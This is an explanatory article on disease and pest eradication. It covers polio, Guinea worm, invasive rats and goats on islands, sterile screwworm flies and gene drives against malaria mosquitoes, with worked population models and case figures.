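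There have already been more polio cases in 2026 than in 2025. Afghanistan had 42 by 25 October, according to ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026), and Pakistan confirmed its twelfth on 4 December, bringing the total to at least 54. WHO had aimed to stop wild transmission during 2026 (*Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

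These counts include only paralysed patients. At one paralysis per 200 infections, 54 cases imply roughly 11,000 infections, nearly all in people who never knew they had the virus. Ring vaccination fails against polio because by the time one child is paralysed, the virus has usually passed through many others. Laboratories test sewage, which can show that the virus is in a city but not who is carrying it. So vaccinators have to reach almost every small child repeatedly. Pakistan's December campaign alone is meant to reach more than 45 million children.

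Polio vaccination campaigns miss children mostly for political reasons. In autumn 2024 the Taliban stopped house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan, and parents now have to bring children to mosques and other fixed sites. Many cannot, a former UNICEF officer says in VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026), which also mentions malnutrition and a shortage of women vaccinators. Afghanistan had 2 cases in 2022 and 6 in 2023, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). Cases rose to 25 in 2024, but the ban covered only the last few months of that year, so it probably worsened the resurgence rather than started it.

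In Pakistan, 10 of the 12 polio cases were in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Insecurity keeps vaccinators away from some children there, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026), and in November suspected militants killed two police officers who were guarding a vaccination team. Pakistan has still cut its cases by more than 99.9% from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s.

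The oral vaccine causes a further difficulty because it contains live, weakened virus, which can spread from child to child and regain the ability to paralyse where few children are immune. The late-July edition of WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026) lists 227 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio in 2025, over four times the number of wild cases that year, and 65 so far in 2026. Type 2 polio still paralyses children more than a decade after WHO declared the wild form eradicated.

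### Guinea worm

People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains tiny water fleas carrying its larvae. About a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, usually on the leg. If the patient cools the blister in a pond, the worm releases new larvae and the cycle starts again.

Guinea worm has no vaccine or drug, so campaigners have had to change what people do. Volunteers taught villagers to strain their water through cloth and to keep anyone with an emerging worm out of the water, as CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate* describes. Villagers can earn $100 or more for reporting a case, and health workers investigated more than a million rumours in 2025. Some 3.5 million people had the disease when the Carter Center took up the campaign in the 1980s. In 2025 there were 10 cases, four each in Chad and Ethiopia and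 two in South Sudan, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low*. A vaccine is evidently not essential if people can block transmission another way.

Dogs are now the main obstacle to eradicating Guinea worm. They carry the same species of worm as people, can catch it by eating infected fish or frogs, and wade into ponds when the worms emerge. The CDC's *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* says that infection in dogs has complicated the campaign since 2012, and that fighting in Mali, South Sudan and Sudan keeps health workers away from some communities. In 2025 there were about 680 known infections in animals, or 68 for every human case. Even if people stopped catching the worm, it could survive in dogs and later infect people again.

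Guinea worm infections fall where owners tether their dogs and bury fish waste. Chad has cut its dog infections by 92% since 2020, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #327* (2026). Cameroon's infections rose in the same river region over that period, partly because floods made tethering impossible. Cameroon had 445 infected animals in 2025, almost two-thirds of all known human and animal cases worldwide.

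The figures for 2026 are mixed. The Carter Center's provisional count for Cameroon was 52 infections from January to March, down from 151 in the same months of 2025. It also reports that infections in Chad's Mayo Kebbi East province fell from 27 in the first four months of 2025 to 10 in the same months of 2026. But *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (Alwihda Info, 2026) reports that officials in another Chadian province, Moyen-Chari, toured communities in November after animal infections there rose again.

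A dog can carry a Guinea worm for months without showing signs, so its owner does not know to tie it up until the worm is emerging. Adam Weiss, who directs the Carter Center's programme, told El Nuevo Día (*El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano*, 2026) that the next step is a test that detects infection earlier, especially in animals.

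## Rats and goats on islands: finding the last animals

Conservation agencies have tried more than 1,500 times to kill all the rats, goats, cats or other introduced animals on an island. These animals eat birds and plants that evolved without them. Eradication is easier on islands because the sea keeps out most newcomers. The results are also easier to measure, because a team can return later to check whether any animals are still alive. A few teams have worked out how many animals they missed, or how much it cost to kill the last ones.

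### The success rate

Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration*, counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate invasive vertebrates on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019. Excluding attempts with no final result and 167 cases in which the animals later reinvaded, 1,081 of 1,227 attempts (88%) succeeded.

| Target | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Reinvaded later | Main method, as a share of successes |
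|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 74 | 88% | 135 | Poison, 95% |
| Mice | 51 | 19 | 73% | 7 | Poison, 98% |
| Cats | 80 | 12 | 87% | 5 | Trapping, 54% |
| Rabbits and hares | 74 | 7 | 91% | 1 | Poison, 55% |
| Goats and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 13 | 92% | 4 | Hunting, 87% |
| Pigs | 24 | 2 | 92% | 1 | Hunting, 88% |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 2 | 96% | 7 | Trapping, 82% |

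Attempts to eradicate mice have the worst record of these groups, plausibly because a mouse lives in such a small area that a narrow gap in the bait can leave several mice with none in reach. Rats account for most of the reinvasions. If reinvasions by rats count as failures, the success rate for rats falls from 88% to 72%.

The overall figure is probably too high for other reasons. Failures often go unreported, as Spatz and colleagues acknowledge, and agencies tend to pick islands they expect to clear. Most of the islands are also small, and the median island cleared of rats covered about 10 hectares, or 14 football pitches. On islands with human residents, the success rate was 82%. If an agency tried to clear ten islands, with an independent 88% chance of success on each, it would clear all ten at the first attempt only 28% of the time.

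### Henderson Island

Henderson, an uninhabited coral island in the South Pacific, covers 43 square kilometres, hundreds of times the area of that median island. Polynesian settlers brought Pacific rats there about 800 years ago. The island normally has 50,000 to 100,000 of them, and they eat the chicks of its seabirds. In August 2011 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British charity, dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait from helicopters, at a cost of about £1.5 million. Staff stayed for three months afterwards and saw no rats, but a visitor saw one in March 2012.

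Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, used DNA to estimate how many had survived. They compared 50 rats trapped in 2009 with 83 trapped after the bait drop, at 18 places in the genome where rats differ from one another. When a few survivors found a new population, some gene variants become more common and others rarer, purely by chance. If a variant had frequency p beforehand and N breeding rats survive, each with two copies of the gene, the typical shift is

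√( p(1−p) / 2N )

If half the gene copies carried a variant, its frequency would typically shift by 1.6 percentage points with 500 survivors, 5 points with 50 and 16 points with 5. The shifts on Henderson fitted about 50. This is an effective population size, which in mammals averages about three-quarters of the real number, so Amos and colleagues estimated that 60 to 80 rats survived. That range is too narrow because it allows only for uncertainty about the ratio. The figure of 50 was itself uncertain by 30 either way, so the true number could be from about 30 to 110.

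Sixty survivors out of 100,000 rats means a kill rate of 99.94%, and 80 out of 50,000 means 99.84%. At the same rates, 5 to 13 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would survive. According to Bond (2019), the rats recovered to two-thirds of their old numbers within two years, so they must have doubled about every 11 weeks.

The new rats descended from survivors of the poisoning. They grouped genetically with the old Henderson rats and were distinguishable from the rats on Pitcairn, the nearest island, about 200 km away. Resistance to the poison did not explain why some rats survived. When the team tested captured rats in 2013, every one that ate the equivalent of half a pellet or more died. The helicopters had dropped hundreds of pellets per rat, and three independent reviews found no fault in the operation.

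Amos and colleagues therefore suggest that a few rats either never came across a pellet or preferred their natural food. The evidence does not show which, and the two explanations call for different remedies. Spreading more bait would help if the rats never found any, but if they preferred natural food, the bait would have to be tastier or the rats hungrier. Timing the baiting for when rats are hungry is difficult in the tropics, where there may be no reliable lean season, and the charity had to commit to a date months in advance.

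Micheletti, Mello and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* that attempts to eradicate black rats fail 2 to 2.4 times as often on tropical islands as in temperate regions. Their own campaign, on the 18-hectare Brazilian island of Ilha do Meio, succeeded. They had planned for 49 rats per hectare but found 540, or nearly 10,000 in total. Crabs were eating the bait and some of it went mouldy, so the team redesigned the bait stations and added hundreds more. About two months later, the density had fallen to 3.5 rats per hectare.

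That is about 63 rats, roughly as many as survived on Henderson. But the Brazilian team kept returning to put out more bait, and by January 2018, five months after the start, its traps caught nothing. Cameras found no rats in 2023 either.

The campaign cost $3,300 per hectare. At that price, a campaign on Henderson would have cost about $14 million, several times what the charity spent. Amos and colleagues say searching the whole island after the bait drop was impractical because the vegetation is dense and the charity would have had to keep a ship and two helicopters there.

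### What the last goats cost

In the Galápagos Islands, the cost of removing each goat rose as goats became scarce. *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) describes a campaign that removed more than 140,000 goats from over 500,000 hectares for $10.5 million. On one island, Santiago, hunters removed 79,579 goats in four and a half years for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats took a year and a half of that time and cost $2 million, or $2,000 each, compared with about $52 each for the earlier goats. The final few cost more than $10,000 each.

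This increase is steep, but a simple model predicts a steeper one. If the cost of finding a goat is inversely proportional to the number left, as in the standard model of commercial hunting, every halving of the population costs the same. Going from 80,000 goats to 1,000 takes a little over six halvings, and going from 1,000 to one takes ten. The model therefore predicts that the last thousand goats would cost about 1.6 times as much as all the others combined, but they cost only half as much as the others. The comparison is rough, partly because kids born during the campaign count towards the total, but the gap is large.

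The most likely reason is that the hunters used goats to find other goats. Goats seek company, so the hunters caught some, fitted them with radio collars and released them. When one of these "Judas goats" joined a group, the hunters followed the signal, shot its companions and left it alive to find more. They also used sterilised females in prolonged heat, called "Mata Hari" goats. Scattered survivors kept gathering around the collared animals, so they remained fairly easy to find, as passenger pigeons were when they nested together.

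The method was most important on Isabela, the largest island in the Galápagos. From April 2004 to May 2005, hunters in helicopters shot 55,657 goats there. From January 2005, once goats were scarce, the team released more than 700 Judas goats. Over 465 days, it checked on them 5,470 times and shot 3,439 goats that were with them and 1,085 others along the way. The last wild goat in the northern part of the island died in December 2005. The whole campaign cost $65 per goat and $9 per hectare, compared with $110 per hectare on Santiago, where most of the hunting was on foot. The team left 266 Judas goats on Isabela to reveal any goats it had missed.

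People then put goats back, and Carrion and colleagues count at least 12 deliberate introductions in the Galápagos since 1990. Fishermen released some goats as a future food supply and others to put pressure on the national park, which manages the waters they fish. At a 2004 protest over fishing permits, protesters threatened on a sign to put goats on Fernandina, the one large island that had never had them. In 2009 the park spent $32,393, including monitoring, to remove six new goats from Santiago, or about $5,400 per goat. In 2011 goats remained on three islands, including Isabela, where a few had survived in the south. Carrion and colleagues conclude that island size no longer limits goat eradication, and that money, bureaucracy and local consent now matter more.

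### One rat, eighteen weeks

Rats are much harder to find than goats, as an experiment in New Zealand showed. James Russell, then a doctoral student at the University of Auckland, released a radio-collared male Norway rat on Motuhoropapa, a tiny island with no other rats. His team wanted to find out how long it would take to catch. According to Live Science's *World's Most Elusive Rat Dead After 18-Week Chase*, the rat roamed the whole island for about four weeks before it settled down. The team then failed to catch it with traps, bait and trained dogs.

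After ten weeks the radio signal disappeared. Droppings with the rat's DNA turned up on Otata, an island 400 metres away. The rat had swum there across open sea, which was then the longest swim on record for a rat. A trap baited with fresh penguin meat caught it 18 weeks after its release, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months* (2005).

This rat was unusually elusive. Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008), in *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats*, repeated the test with single male rats on several islands and caught half of them within two weeks. Permanent networks of traps and other devices worked better than a search begun after the rat had landed. Russell, Clout and Towns (2007), in *Early detection and eradication of invading rats*, gave a success rate close to 100% where the devices covered an entire island. On islands too large to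 cover, some rats could avoid detection for many months.

Ordinary methods probably fail mainly because the last rats have plenty to eat. Russell, Towns and Clout (2008) explain in *Review of rat invasion biology* that most rat control relies on hunger. Crowded rats compete for food and readily take bait, but a lone rat on an island full of birds and insects doesn't need it. A given amount of bait may therefore kill a smaller share of the rats as the campaign nears its end.

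A lone rat is also hard to find. *Exploratory behaviour of colonizing rats* (2010) describes three males released one after another on a rat-free island. They apparently moved at random and ranged over larger areas than rats do in a dense population.

A lone male will die without offspring, but a few survivors of both sexes can repopulate an island. On 90-hectare Coppermine Island, managers believed they had eradicated Pacific rats in March 1993. They found rats again in May, and by the end of the year rats had spread across the island. For this reason the Department of Conservation, New Zealand's conservation agency, usually waits two years before it checks an island and declares success, so that any survivors have time to multiply.

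### Predator Free 2050

New Zealand is trying to eradicate rats, possums, stoats, ferrets and weasels from the entire country by 2050, a goal its government set in 2016. The country covers about 27 million hectares, more than 50 times the area of the Galápagos goat campaign, and about five million people live there.

The programme achieved two of its seven goals for 2025, according to the Department of Conservation's *Review of progress against the PF 2025 goals*. It developed ways of eradicating predators on farmland, and greatly extended the area where trapping and poisoning suppress them, to over 2.5 million hectares, though this suppression has to continue indefinitely. The programme did not clear a city or all of the uninhabited offshore islands, or develop a new technology that could eradicate even one small predator from the mainland.

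The most promising result comes from South Westland, a thinly populated part of the South Island. Initial assessments indicate that a project there has cleared at least 20,000 hectares, less than a thousandth of the country, without using fences. An independent check is under way. The programme calls this "elimination" rather than eradication because, although no resident animals are left, newcomers still wander in and teams must catch them before they breed.

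In Wellington, the capital, teams have removed possums, rats, stoats and weasels from the Miramar Peninsula. Predator Free 2050's *PF2050 achievements paper* (2024) describes this as a first for an unfenced urban area in New Zealand. The peninsula covers 1,000 hectares and has sea on most sides, so it is easier to defend than the rest of the city.

The government closed the company that funded much of this work in 2025 and moved its responsibilities to the Department of Conservation, according to RNZ's *Predator Free 2050 committed to 'professional' transition as it hands over years* (2025). Modest new funding has followed. In June 2026 ministers announced NZ$10 million over five years for Auckland, the largest city, including the city's first urban elimination project on the mainland, according to the New Zealand Government's *$10m to accelerate predator free in Auckland Tāmaki Makaurau*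 (2026). Wellington had recently received NZ$5.5 million.

Meanwhile, the Department of Conservation's *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), the programme's strategy to 2030, adds feral cats to the list of targets. About 40% of households keep a pet cat, and the programme will never target pets, so unwanted pets could keep replenishing the feral population unless the law changes. The department wants national rules on cat ownership.

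One of the strategy's goals for 2030 is a predator-free city. The Department of Conservation's separate action plan for the same years calls for a proof of concept for a technique that is neither a poison nor a trap. The strategy leaves the decision on whether to expand nationally until after this period of research. Its timeline for 2050 still has eradication unfinished in at least one city.

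## Screwworm flies and malaria mosquitoes: eradication by preventing reproduction

Poison works less well on the last rats because someone has to put the bait where they will eat it. Two methods of insect control avoid this problem by working through mating. Nobody has to find the last wild insects because they look for mates themselves. In the sterile insect technique, pest controllers release huge numbers of factory-bred males whose offspring die as embryos. With a gene drive, they would release far fewer insects, carrying an altered gene that nearly all their offspring inherit and that makes females sterile once it is common.

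The sterile insect technique cleared the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living animals, from North and Central America, but the fly has since returned. Gene drives have wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes.

### Knipling's arithmetic

The American entomologist Edward Knipling thought of using sterile insects in 1937, but nobody found a practical way to sterilise them until the 1950s, according to *Irradiated Male Tsetse from a 40-Year-Old Colony Are Still Competitive*. That method was gamma radiation, which, according to the FAO, damages the chromosomes in a male's sperm so that the eggs he fertilises start to develop and then die. Knipling set out the method's principles and limits in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication* (1955).

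Suppose a wild population has N fertile males and as many females, and grows R-fold in each generation if left alone. Pest controllers add S sterile males. If females choose mates at random, a share N/(N+S) of them mate with a fertile male, so the number of wild males in the next generation is

N′ = R × N × N/(N+S)

*Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* (Dame, Curtis and colleagues, 2009) reproduces Knipling's example, in which 9 million sterile males are released every generation into a population that has 1 million wild males and would otherwise grow fivefold each generation. At first, only one female in ten mates with a fertile male, so even with fivefold growth the next generation has just 500,000 wild males. The next 9 million sterile males then compete with half as many wild males as before. The last column below shows the effect of an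 insecticide that kills 90% of the insects in every generation.

| Generation | Wild males, with sterile releases | Sterile males per wild male | Females with a fertile mate | Wild males, with insecticide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 5% | 500,000 |
| 3 | 132,000 | 68 | 1.4% | 250,000 |
| 4 | 9,500 | 950 | 0.1% | 125,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 180,000 | 0.0006% | 62,500 |
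| 6 | 0 | | | 31,250 |

Insecticide and sterile males both halve the population in the first generation. Sterile males reduce it to less than one insect in five generations. Insecticide keeps halving it each generation, so it takes 20 generations to do the same, even if it continues to kill 90% of the insects to the end.

The last insects still take the most effort to remove. The first release uses 18 sterile males for each wild male it removes, and the fifth uses 180,000. But the number of sterile males released in each generation stays the same, whereas the goat hunters in the Galápagos had to spend more and more time searching.

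Sterile releases are much weaker against a large population. The formula gives a decline only if

N < S/(R−1)

which in Knipling's example is 2.25 million. If the population starts at 3 million, the same 9 million sterile males let it grow to 3.75 million, and it then grows faster in each generation. The releases in effect create a strong Allee effect, with its threshold at 2.25 million. Robinson, Knols and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual framework and rationale*, therefore recommend combining sterile males with methods that work well on dense populations. Against 10 million wild males, a factory would need to supply more than 40 million sterile ones per generation. If insecticide first kills 90% of the insects, 9 million are enough.

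Tsetse flies spread sleeping sickness. Between 1983 and 1985, pest controllers in Burkina Faso eradicated them from a farming area of 3,000 square kilometres by combining insecticide-treated targets with sterile males.

A campaign has to treat the whole area. *The Insect Pest Control Laboratory of the Joint FAO/IAEA Programme* describes another of Knipling's calculations, which compares two campaigns over five years. One kills 99% of the pest each year on 90% of the land and leaves the other 10% untreated, while the second kills only 90% each year but covers all the land. The first ends with 100 times as many insects as the second.

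### What goes wrong in the field

In the model, factory-bred males are as good at finding mates as wild ones, but in practice they seldom are. If they were half as good in Knipling's example, eradication would take eight generations instead of five. If they were only 40% as good, the wild population would grow. Dame and colleagues cite a mosquito whose sterile males were 75% as competitive as wild males in cage tests but only 25% to 33% as competitive after release, so a programme could fail in the field even if its males did well in the laboratory.

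The earliest mosquito trials failed. In Florida in 1959 and 1960, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) released more than 300,000 sterile males and saw no effect on the fertility of wild females. Later studies suggested that life in a laboratory colony had changed how the males mated.

A 1971 trial at Lake Apastapeque in El Salvador went much better. The researchers started with only about two sterile males per wild male, and within about five months they could find no mosquitoes of that species there. According to the formula, a two-to-one ratio works only if the population grows less than threefold per generation. The growth rate at the lake ranged from 0.4 to 4.8 over the year, and the team began near the end of the dry season, when growth was low.

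The next trial in El Salvador covered ten times the area. At first, the team kept males in cages for two or three days while it poisoned the females among them, which left the males unable to compete for mates. The team solved this problem with a new strain whose females it could kill as eggs. Together with measures against larvae, the new strain cut the population by 97% in four months. The money then ran out as the country fell into civil disorder. A 97% reduction fails Parkes's standard for eradication, though the population was falling when the work stopped.

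Insects can also compensate for lost eggs. Mosquito larvae often crowd into small pools where many starve. Robinson and colleagues point out that if half the larvae would have died of crowding anyway, preventing half the eggs from hatching makes no difference to the number of adults. In one Florida experiment, a mosquito population's growth rate rose from fivefold to tenfold per generation after its numbers fell. At tenfold growth, it takes nine sterile males for each wild male just to hold the population steady.

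Newcomers are a worse problem for sterile-male releases than for poisoning campaigns, because sterile males have little effect on females that have already mated. If 100 mated females fly in each generation and each leaves five daughters, the population settles at about 500 females, however many sterile males the planes drop. Researchers in Delhi released up to 300,000 sterile males a day, but mated females from outside still cancelled much of the effect. In the small apple orchards of British Columbia, newcomers raise the necessary ratio to 40 sterile codling moths per wild one, according to *Twenty-five Years of Research Experience with the Sterile Insect Technique*.

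### How the screwworm disappeared from North America

A female screwworm fly lives for about three weeks and may lay 3,000 eggs. She lays them in open wounds, sometimes as small as a calf's healing navel. The maggots burrow into the flesh and can kill the animal.

The species suited Knipling's method because people could rear it in factories and females normally mate only once. *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* lists single mating as one of the technique's requirements. Dame and colleagues call that a misunderstanding, and the arithmetic supports their view. If a female mates several times and sterile sperm compete equally with fertile sperm, she loses the same share of her eggs on average as a female that mates once.

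Sterile flies were first used successfully in 1954, on the Caribbean island of Curaçao. The United States then released up to 500 million a week and considered the screwworm eradicated in 1966. But clearing one country was evidently not enough while the fly still bred in neighbouring Mexico. US cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 in 1972, according to a CNN report on KSL, a Utah news site.

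The United States and its partners therefore pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to Panama, which took more than 40 years in all. They stopped at the Darién, a narrow strip of rainforest between Panama and Colombia, and dropped sterile flies there every week to mate with any screwworms coming north from South America. Francisco Javier Calderón, the head of Mexico's animal and plant health agency, says that 20 to 30 million flies a week maintained this barrier (Jiménez, 2026, *Descartan falta de presupuesto ante gusano barrenador*). That is about a twentieth of what the United States had needed to clear its own territory.

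Holding the barrier was so much cheaper that governments gave up the capacity to breed sterile flies in larger numbers. A plant in the Mexican state of Chiapas, which had bred them since 1976, closed in 2012, and Panama's was eventually the only one left. Dave Taylor, an entomologist who had worked on the programme at the USDA, blamed the closures on overconfidence and told CNN there was no contingency plan for an outbreak.

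### The return of the screwworm

The screwworm broke through the barrier in early 2023, when Panama's plant was making about 20 million flies a week. Its output reached 100 million a week in November 2024, the month Mexico confirmed its first case. The UN's food agency blames the breach on more animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026).

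On 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed screwworm in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas (USDA APHIS, *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*). By 29 November there were 191 confirmed animal cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

| Month of 2026 | June | July | August | September | October | November (to the 29th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US cases in animals | 30 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 36 | 104 |

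In Marfa Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, attributes the summer lull to heat and drought, which the flies survive poorly. The jump in autumn supports her explanation, since the releases had continued throughout. The low summer figures had looked like a success, and in August the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, contrasted them with warnings in June that recovery would take a decade.

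The counts also miss animals that nobody examines. Ranchers inspect their cattle, but few people inspect deer, and only two of the 191 cases were in wild elk. Officials class 94 of the cases as inactive. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) explains that the animal in an inactive case needs no further measures, but the area around it may still be infested.

The US outbreak is small compared with Mexico's. Calderón put the Mexican total at about 53,000 animal cases since November 2024, with around 1,700 still active, down from a peak of 2,400. The Daily Beast's *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge*, from early December, reports more than 1,500 active cases. Mexico had also recorded 899 human cases and 10 deaths by 21 November, according to Excélsior's *Suman 899 casos de miasis en humanos por gusano barrenador en México* (2026).

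### Too few flies

The plants in Panama and Mexico now produce about 150 million sterile flies a week, or 30% of the 500 million that the United States used in the 1960s. Calderón gives 100 million for Panama and 50 million for the new Mexican plant, at Metapa in Chiapas. Marfa Public Radio gives a combined estimate of about 200 million, which matches what the two plants could make at full capacity. But Metapa opened only in June, and Calderón expects it to reach 100 million a week in early 2027.

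Half of those flies are female and do nothing to stop wild females from breeding. They may even distract the sterile males. The USDA is testing a genetically altered strain in Panama that produces only males, which would double the number of sterile males each plant produces.

The FAO says eradication requires at least ten sterile screwworms for every wild one throughout the infested area, so a fixed supply quickly falls short as an outbreak spreads. If Knipling's 9 million sterile males had to cover three areas with a million wild males each, every area would get three sterile males for every wild one, and all three populations would grow by 25% in the first generation and faster after that. If planes released them all in one area, they could clear it in five generations, but the other two populations would grow unchecked and mated females would spread from them.

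US officials now face roughly this choice. The USDA moved some of its sterile fly releases from Texas to Arizona and New Mexico as the fly spread west, and more cases then turned up in South Texas. All the flies from both plants go to northern Mexico and the United States, so southern Mexico and Central America have to rely on inspecting and treating animals.

A third plant, in Edinburg, Texas, should open in April 2027. The USDA plans for it to make 100 million flies a week by the end of that year and up to 300 million by late 2028. The three plants' combined capacity would then match the old 500 million, although Panama and Mexico will need some of the flies. Some experts think it could take a decade to push the screwworm back to Panama.

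Knipling's method can still eliminate a population. It did so in the United States and later in Libya, where a campaign in 1990 and 1991 eradicated an introduced population. But nobody cleared South America, so flies could always reach the barrier, and a supply of sterile flies large enough to stop a few arrivals was too small once they had multiplied. *Evolutionary decay and the prospects for long-term disease intervention* notes that releases have to continue indefinitely or until the population disappears.

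### How a gene drive spreads

A gene drive could, in principle, do without most of the factories because it multiplies in the wild. An animal normally has two copies of each gene and passes on one of them, so an altered copy goes to half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share, usually with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. The drive cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching place, and the cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as a template (Collins, 2018, *Gene drives in our future*). The cell now has two copies of the drive, and the process repeats in the next generation.

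Let q be the share of all copies of the gene in the population that carry the drive, and e the share of ordinary copies that the drive converts in the eggs and sperm of its carriers. An animal that inherited one copy passes the drive to (1+e)/2 of its offspring. If mating is random and the drive does no harm, then in the next generation

q′ = q + e × q(1−q)

With ordinary inheritance, e is zero and q does not change. If 95% of a carrier's offspring inherit the drive, e is 0.9, and the drive spreads from 1% to nearly 100% in ten generations.

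| Generation | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene copies with the drive | 1% | 4% | 12% | 37% | 80% | 99% |
| Animals that inherit two copies | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% | 64% | 98% |

The bottom row shows how a drive that sterilises females can spread. Designers target a gene of which a female needs only one working copy to breed. While the drive is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy of it and breeds normally. Sterile females become common only after the drive is widespread. A real drive of this kind would spread a little more slowly than in the table, because females with two copies leave no offspring.

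Sterile males become more effective directly because the target population shrinks, whereas a gene drive's effect depends on how common the drive is among the surviving insects. That share also keeps rising as the population shrinks, so the last generations have the highest proportion of sterile females.

How quickly preventing reproduction can eradicate a species depends on the length of its generations. Ten generations take mosquitoes less than a year but take humans more than 250 years.

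### Malaria mosquitoes in cages

Malaria killed an estimated 597,000 people in 2023, most of them young children in Africa. *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* (Glossop, Peto and Adhikari, 2025) reviews attempts to build gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry it. Mosquitoes passed the early drives to more than 95% of their offspring, but the drives harmed the insects, and resistance soon appeared. Some mosquitoes had a version of the target gene that the drive could not cut, and they reproduced more successfully than the rest.

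Researchers then targeted *doublesex*, a gene that controls whether a mosquito develops as a male or a female. The gene varies little between individuals because most changes to it are severely harmful. A mutation that protects it from the drive is therefore likely to stop it from working, so a female with two mutated copies does not benefit. In cage experiments, the *doublesex* drive spread to every mosquito, and the populations collapsed within 7 to 11 generations.

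Trials in large cages gave the same result. Glossop and colleagues describe these as the most realistic tests as of their September 2025 review, and report an argument that the technical barriers to gene drives are now solved. The trials show that the drive can eliminate a mixed, freely mating population, which few methods of pest control can match, but they cannot show what would happen in a far larger wild population spread over a continent.

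### Obstacles in the wild

The chance of resistance depends partly on population size. Suppose one mosquito in 100 million carries a working version of *doublesex* that the drive cannot cut. An experiment with 10,000 mosquitoes would have a one in 10,000 chance of including one. A region with a billion mosquitoes would have about ten from the start, and their descendants could keep reproducing while most other females were sterile. The true rate for *doublesex* may be much lower, but cage trials are too small to measure it.

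Resistance is less of a risk with sterile males. Robinson and colleagues point out that radiation damages sperm in many different places, so no single mutation can protect the wild population. Designers of gene drives can reduce the risk by combining the *doublesex* drive with a second drive that skews the sex ratio.

Geography can also prevent a drive from eradicating a species. A drive spreads only by mating, and Collins notes that its carriers must be able to reach most or all of the separate groups that make up the species. They may never reach an isolated group. The drive may also wipe out a local population before any carrier leaves, and mosquitoes without the drive can then recolonise the empty habitat. Kaebnick, Collins and Jayaram write in *The Prospect of Using Genome Editing for Deliberate Extinction* that computer modelling of *Anopheles gambiae*, one of the main carriers of malaria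 in Africa, suggests a drive against female fertility could greatly reduce the species' numbers across a region but probably would not make it extinct.

Malaria also has many carriers, so a campaign against it might need several gene drives. A drive in *Anopheles gambiae* would not affect *Anopheles stephensi*, an invasive species that thrives in cities and resists current insecticides, because the two do not interbreed. But some closely related species within the *gambiae* group do occasionally interbreed, so a drive could spread to species that nobody meant to target and remove them too.

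Some designs limit the spread. In a "daisy-chain" drive, the altered gene needs other genes that become rarer with each generation, so it eventually stops spreading. Such a drive would suit a government that wanted to clear the species from one district, but it could not reach every population.

### Field programmes

Gene drives for mosquitoes had not been tested outside cages when Glossop and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was waiting for decisions on how to test them outdoors and who should decide. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences concluded that there was not enough evidence to support releasing them into the environment. It recommended moving in stages from the laboratory to controlled field trials, and only then to wider releases.

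Mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's decision to release a gene drive could affect its neighbours. People also cannot opt out of a gene drive as they can refuse a vaccine or a bed net. Lack of political consent has already held up simpler work. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso halted the activities of Target Malaria, a research group that had released genetically modified mosquitoes without gene drives there.

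Genetic work on the screwworm is further along in the field, since the USDA's male-only flies were in trials in Panama in 2026. These flies don't carry a gene drive either, so the factory still has to breed and sterilise every fly it releases, and the effect ends when the releases stop.

### When extinction might be acceptable

Kaebnick and colleagues examined the ethics of these methods in *Science* in 2025 and concluded that deliberately making a species extinct might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. They considered the screwworm, *Anopheles gambiae* and the invasive rodents that kill seabirds on islands.

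The case for extinction is strongest for the screwworm. Its maggots must eat living flesh, so the species cannot survive without harming its hosts. As long as it survives in South America, the countries to the north must pay for a barrier. Geneticists have already identified genes for female development and fertility that a gene drive could target.

The mosquito is a harder case because malaria comes from a parasite it carries. Glossop and colleagues describe a different kind of gene drive, which leaves the mosquitoes alive but makes them worse at transmitting the parasite. Models predict that it would cut transmission by 65% to 90%. If it worked well enough, nobody would need to remove the mosquito. But the parasite could evolve resistance, which would strengthen the case for removing the mosquito.

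Conservationists want to clear rodents only from particular islands. But a few carriers that reached the mainland on a ship could, in principle, accidentally start a worldwide extinction.

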